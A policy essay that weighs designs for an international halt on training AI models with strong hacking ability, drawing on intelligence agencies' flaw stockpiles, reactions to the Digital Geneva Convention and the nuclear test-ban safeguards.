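Christopher Painter, the State Department's top cyber official, said Microsoft's proposal for a "Digital Geneva Convention" "misses the mark" and argued that a treaty would limit how the United States could build partnerships against cyber attackers (Weber 2017, *State Dept.'s top cyber official rejects call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*). A NATO-affiliated research centre also rejected the proposal after WannaCry and NotPetya, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NATO cyber group rejects Microsoft's call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*.

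Others thought it was too early for a treaty. Ermert's *A Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) describes a meeting in Geneva that December where Tobias Feakin, Australia's cyber ambassador, warned of negotiations lasting a decade while technology moved on. Ben Hiller, who worked on cyber security at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, thought a treaty desirable in the long run but doubted that governments would discuss one in the current climate. Bangladesh's technology minister, however, called Microsoft's initiative a possible start. Microsoft itself expected a binding agreement to take decades, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017).

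By then the demand also seemed less strict. Ermert describes a list of issues for the convention that included a "clear policy" for acquiring, retaining, using and reporting flaws. The White House had published the VEP charter a month earlier, so the United States could arguably have said it already had such a policy.

In public, these officials talked about timing and diplomatic freedom, and none argued that spies needed their stockpiled software flaws. Some may have been giving their real reasons. The episode is better evidence that governments resist binding rules on disclosure than of why they do.

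A disclosure period would be easier to accept if it covered only the flaws that AI companies and other civilians found, and left agencies' existing secrets to national rules. But suppose the American company in the scenario finds 5,000 flaws in March and tells the makers of the affected products. Makers that count as providers in China have two days to tell the industry ministry, so the MSS could see some of the flaws weeks before China's own model passed the test. The NSA would have good reason to complain, and the MSS could make a similar complaint about reports sent to Gold Eagle, which the Pentagon helps to run.

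Both governments could count the patches, which are mostly public. They couldn't count the flaws that the other side had decided not to report.

### What the United States offered its weapons laboratories

A government could also compensate its agencies for what they would lose in a halt. The closest precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. Weapons laboratories had relied on test explosions to develop warheads and check that they worked.

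An earlier treaty, signed in 1963, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four "safeguards", including an aggressive testing programme and the upkeep of the laboratories. The military accepted the treaty because it could keep testing underground. The equivalent for AI would be a halt with a large security exemption.

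In August 1995 President Clinton supported a ban on nuclear test explosions of any size, this time with no exception for underground tests. His statement, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1995), made joining conditional on new safeguards. The main one was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which would use science and experiments to keep existing warheads safe and reliable. The other commitments, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, included modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, a basic capability to resume testing, and continued research and development.

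Clinton also said that if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify an essential type of warhead with high confidence, he would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to use the treaty's "supreme national interests" clause as a way out and resume testing. International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, a government fact sheet, also lists better intelligence and monitoring as part of the package.

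Congress appropriated $6.384 billion for weapons activities in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. That budget line includes nuclear stockpile stewardship, and it was more than 200 times the $30 million set aside that year for the American contribution to the global system that detects nuclear tests.

### Why did the Senate still say no?

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators debated whether the country could maintain its weapons without testing, whether it could verify that others were complying, and how the treaty would affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

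The safeguards mainly addressed maintenance, and even there they didn't convince everyone. Spring (1999) argued in *Why the Administration's Stockpile Stewardship Will Harm the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, a Heritage Foundation report published days before the vote, that the programme would harm the deterrent. Senator Jon Kyl had also put questions to the laboratory directors, whose written answers are in the record of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267* (1997). If a government guarantees that its experts can manage without something, the guarantee's opponents can use any doubts those experts have.

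Clinton conceded in 1995 that American monitoring would not detect very small nuclear tests with high confidence, and he promised research to improve the monitoring. More money for American laboratories could help the United States cope with that uncertainty, but it wouldn't let it see what was happening at a Russian or Chinese test site.

The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and its moratorium continued after the vote. So did spending on the weapons programme, which reached $8.846 billion for 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). Guaranteed resources may therefore have made restraint tolerable, even though they weren't enough to get the treaty ratified. But the country already had decades of test data, and it may have kept the moratorium for other reasons.

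### Would the same offer work for hackers?

Compensating an intelligence agency for a halt would cost little compared with the nuclear weapons budget. Suppose the next model would have cut the cost of finding a flaw to a tenth and halved a flaw's average life. By the earlier formula, the agency's stockpile would have grown fivefold, so the agency would need five times its old budget to build the same stockpile without the model. The NSA's leaked 2013 budget for buying flaws was $25 million. Five times that is $125 million, about 2 percent of the nuclear weapons budget in 2010. The 2013 figure is only a rough guide, and a sudden increase in spending might just raise skilled researchers' pay. Still, lack of money probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

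The other promises are harder to transfer.

| Promise in the test ban | Equivalent in an AI halt | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing warheads reliable | Pay people to maintain exploits and check new flaws | A maker can patch a flaw tomorrow, however well the agency maintains its exploit |
| Keep good scientists at the laboratories | Pay flaw hunters and AI engineers enough to stay | The engineers who train frontier models mostly work for companies, which a halt would also hurt |
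| Stay able to resume testing | Keep chips and staff ready to train | The same chips could start a secret run at once |
| Improve monitoring | Fund inspectors and spying on data centres | Training doesn't shake the ground as an explosion does |
| Leave if a warhead can't be certified | Leave if secret access falls too far | Secret access always falls, so an agency could invoke this at any time |

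Computing power causes the most trouble. A nuclear laboratory can use supercomputers to study its warheads without detonating one. An agency denied its next AI model would naturally ask for more computers to run its current one, but those computers might also be able to train a successor. In the scenario, Congress might compensate the NSA with a large new data centre in April. The MSS would see a building that could be harmless or a serious breach of the halt, and would ask Beijing for one of its own.

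The guarantee should therefore pay mostly for people and for computing at registered sites where inspectors could look for signs of training without reading the agency's work. An agency might reasonably doubt that its work would stay secret during such inspections.

A guarantee of funding also has to outlast the next budget. American agencies could get a multi-year appropriation, but a later Congress could change it. The Chinese government could promise its intelligence services anything, and Washington would have little way to confirm that it had kept the promise, though this would matter mainly if the services' cooperation depended on it.

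### How the six designs compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above, since no service has commented on any of these designs. The resources row covers a halt on training combined with guaranteed funds.

| Design | Would a service accept it? | Would it stop dangerous training? | Could a rival check? | Result in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security exemption | Probably | No, if contractors qualify | Hardly at all | Both companies continue in secret |
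| Halt on training, existing models stay | Reluctantly | Mostly | Partly | Each service keeps one model and gets no successor |
| Threshold at autonomous attack | Probably | Perhaps too late | Less than a plain halt on training | Both successors go ahead |
| Approved users only | Yes, if it is on the list | No | No | Both successors go ahead, with limited access |
| Halt until people patch | No, if it must disclose its own flaws | For a time | Patches yes, secret flaws no | Makers catch up, and each service sees some flaws early |
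| Halt with guaranteed resources | More willingly than a plain halt | Mostly, if the money doesn't pay for training | Partly, with registered sites | Services get staff and computing in place of successors |

Intelligence agencies would most readily accept halt designs that don't stop training, or that stop it late. That is some reason to be pessimistic, but a government can agree to a halt its agencies dislike, as long as they lose little enough that they don't try hard to prevent it.

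### The least bad combination

The best prospect is a halt on training, with other designs used to limit what agencies and the public would lose:

1. When the first model passes the public tests, no one anywhere may start a training run above a fixed size. A registered run already under way may continue for up to 60 days, but must stop if its model passes.
2. The size limit also applies to governments and their contractors. Below it, an agency may adapt existing models without explaining why.
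3. Existing models stay in use, including for intelligence work, but nobody may publish a model that has passed the tests for anyone to download.
4. AI companies report the flaws they find to the makers. Agencies keep or disclose the flaws they already hold under national rules.
5. Each government funds its agencies to replace lost access with staff and with computing at registered sites.
6. The halt ends when makers have patched an agreed share of the serious flaws in essential products, or after two years. A party can leave earlier if it presents evidence of cheating.

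In the scenario, the American company would stop on 1 March. The Chinese company would finish its registered run, pass on 1 April and stop as well. The MSS would catch up by a month, and in return Beijing would have less reason to finish the run in secret. Each service would have a strong model but not its successor.

This would still be a poor deal for a leading intelligence service, which would probably prefer an exemption or limits on its rivals alone. A president would have to decide that restraining everyone else was worth the loss, and a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The test-ban vote suggests that senators would be much more concerned about Chinese cheating than about the NSA's budget.

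A determined cheat could disguise reinforcement learning as ordinary use of a model, or train at an unregistered site. Better harnesses would keep improving models' hacking ability during the halt. The 60-day allowance could also let one more company reach the threshold while everyone was trying to stop.

The combination would leave existing stockpiles almost untouched. An agency could still keep quiet about a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue and then lose control of the exploit. Requiring agencies to disclose such flaws would reduce that risk, but would make them more likely to oppose the halt.

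The end date is a weakness too. Patching reduces the damage that a known kind of model can do to existing software. It doesn't show that a more powerful successor would be safe to train, so a two-year halt might only postpone the same decision. A longer halt would give people more time to solve that problem, but agencies would have to do without a better model for longer, and any side that cheated would have more time to get ahead.
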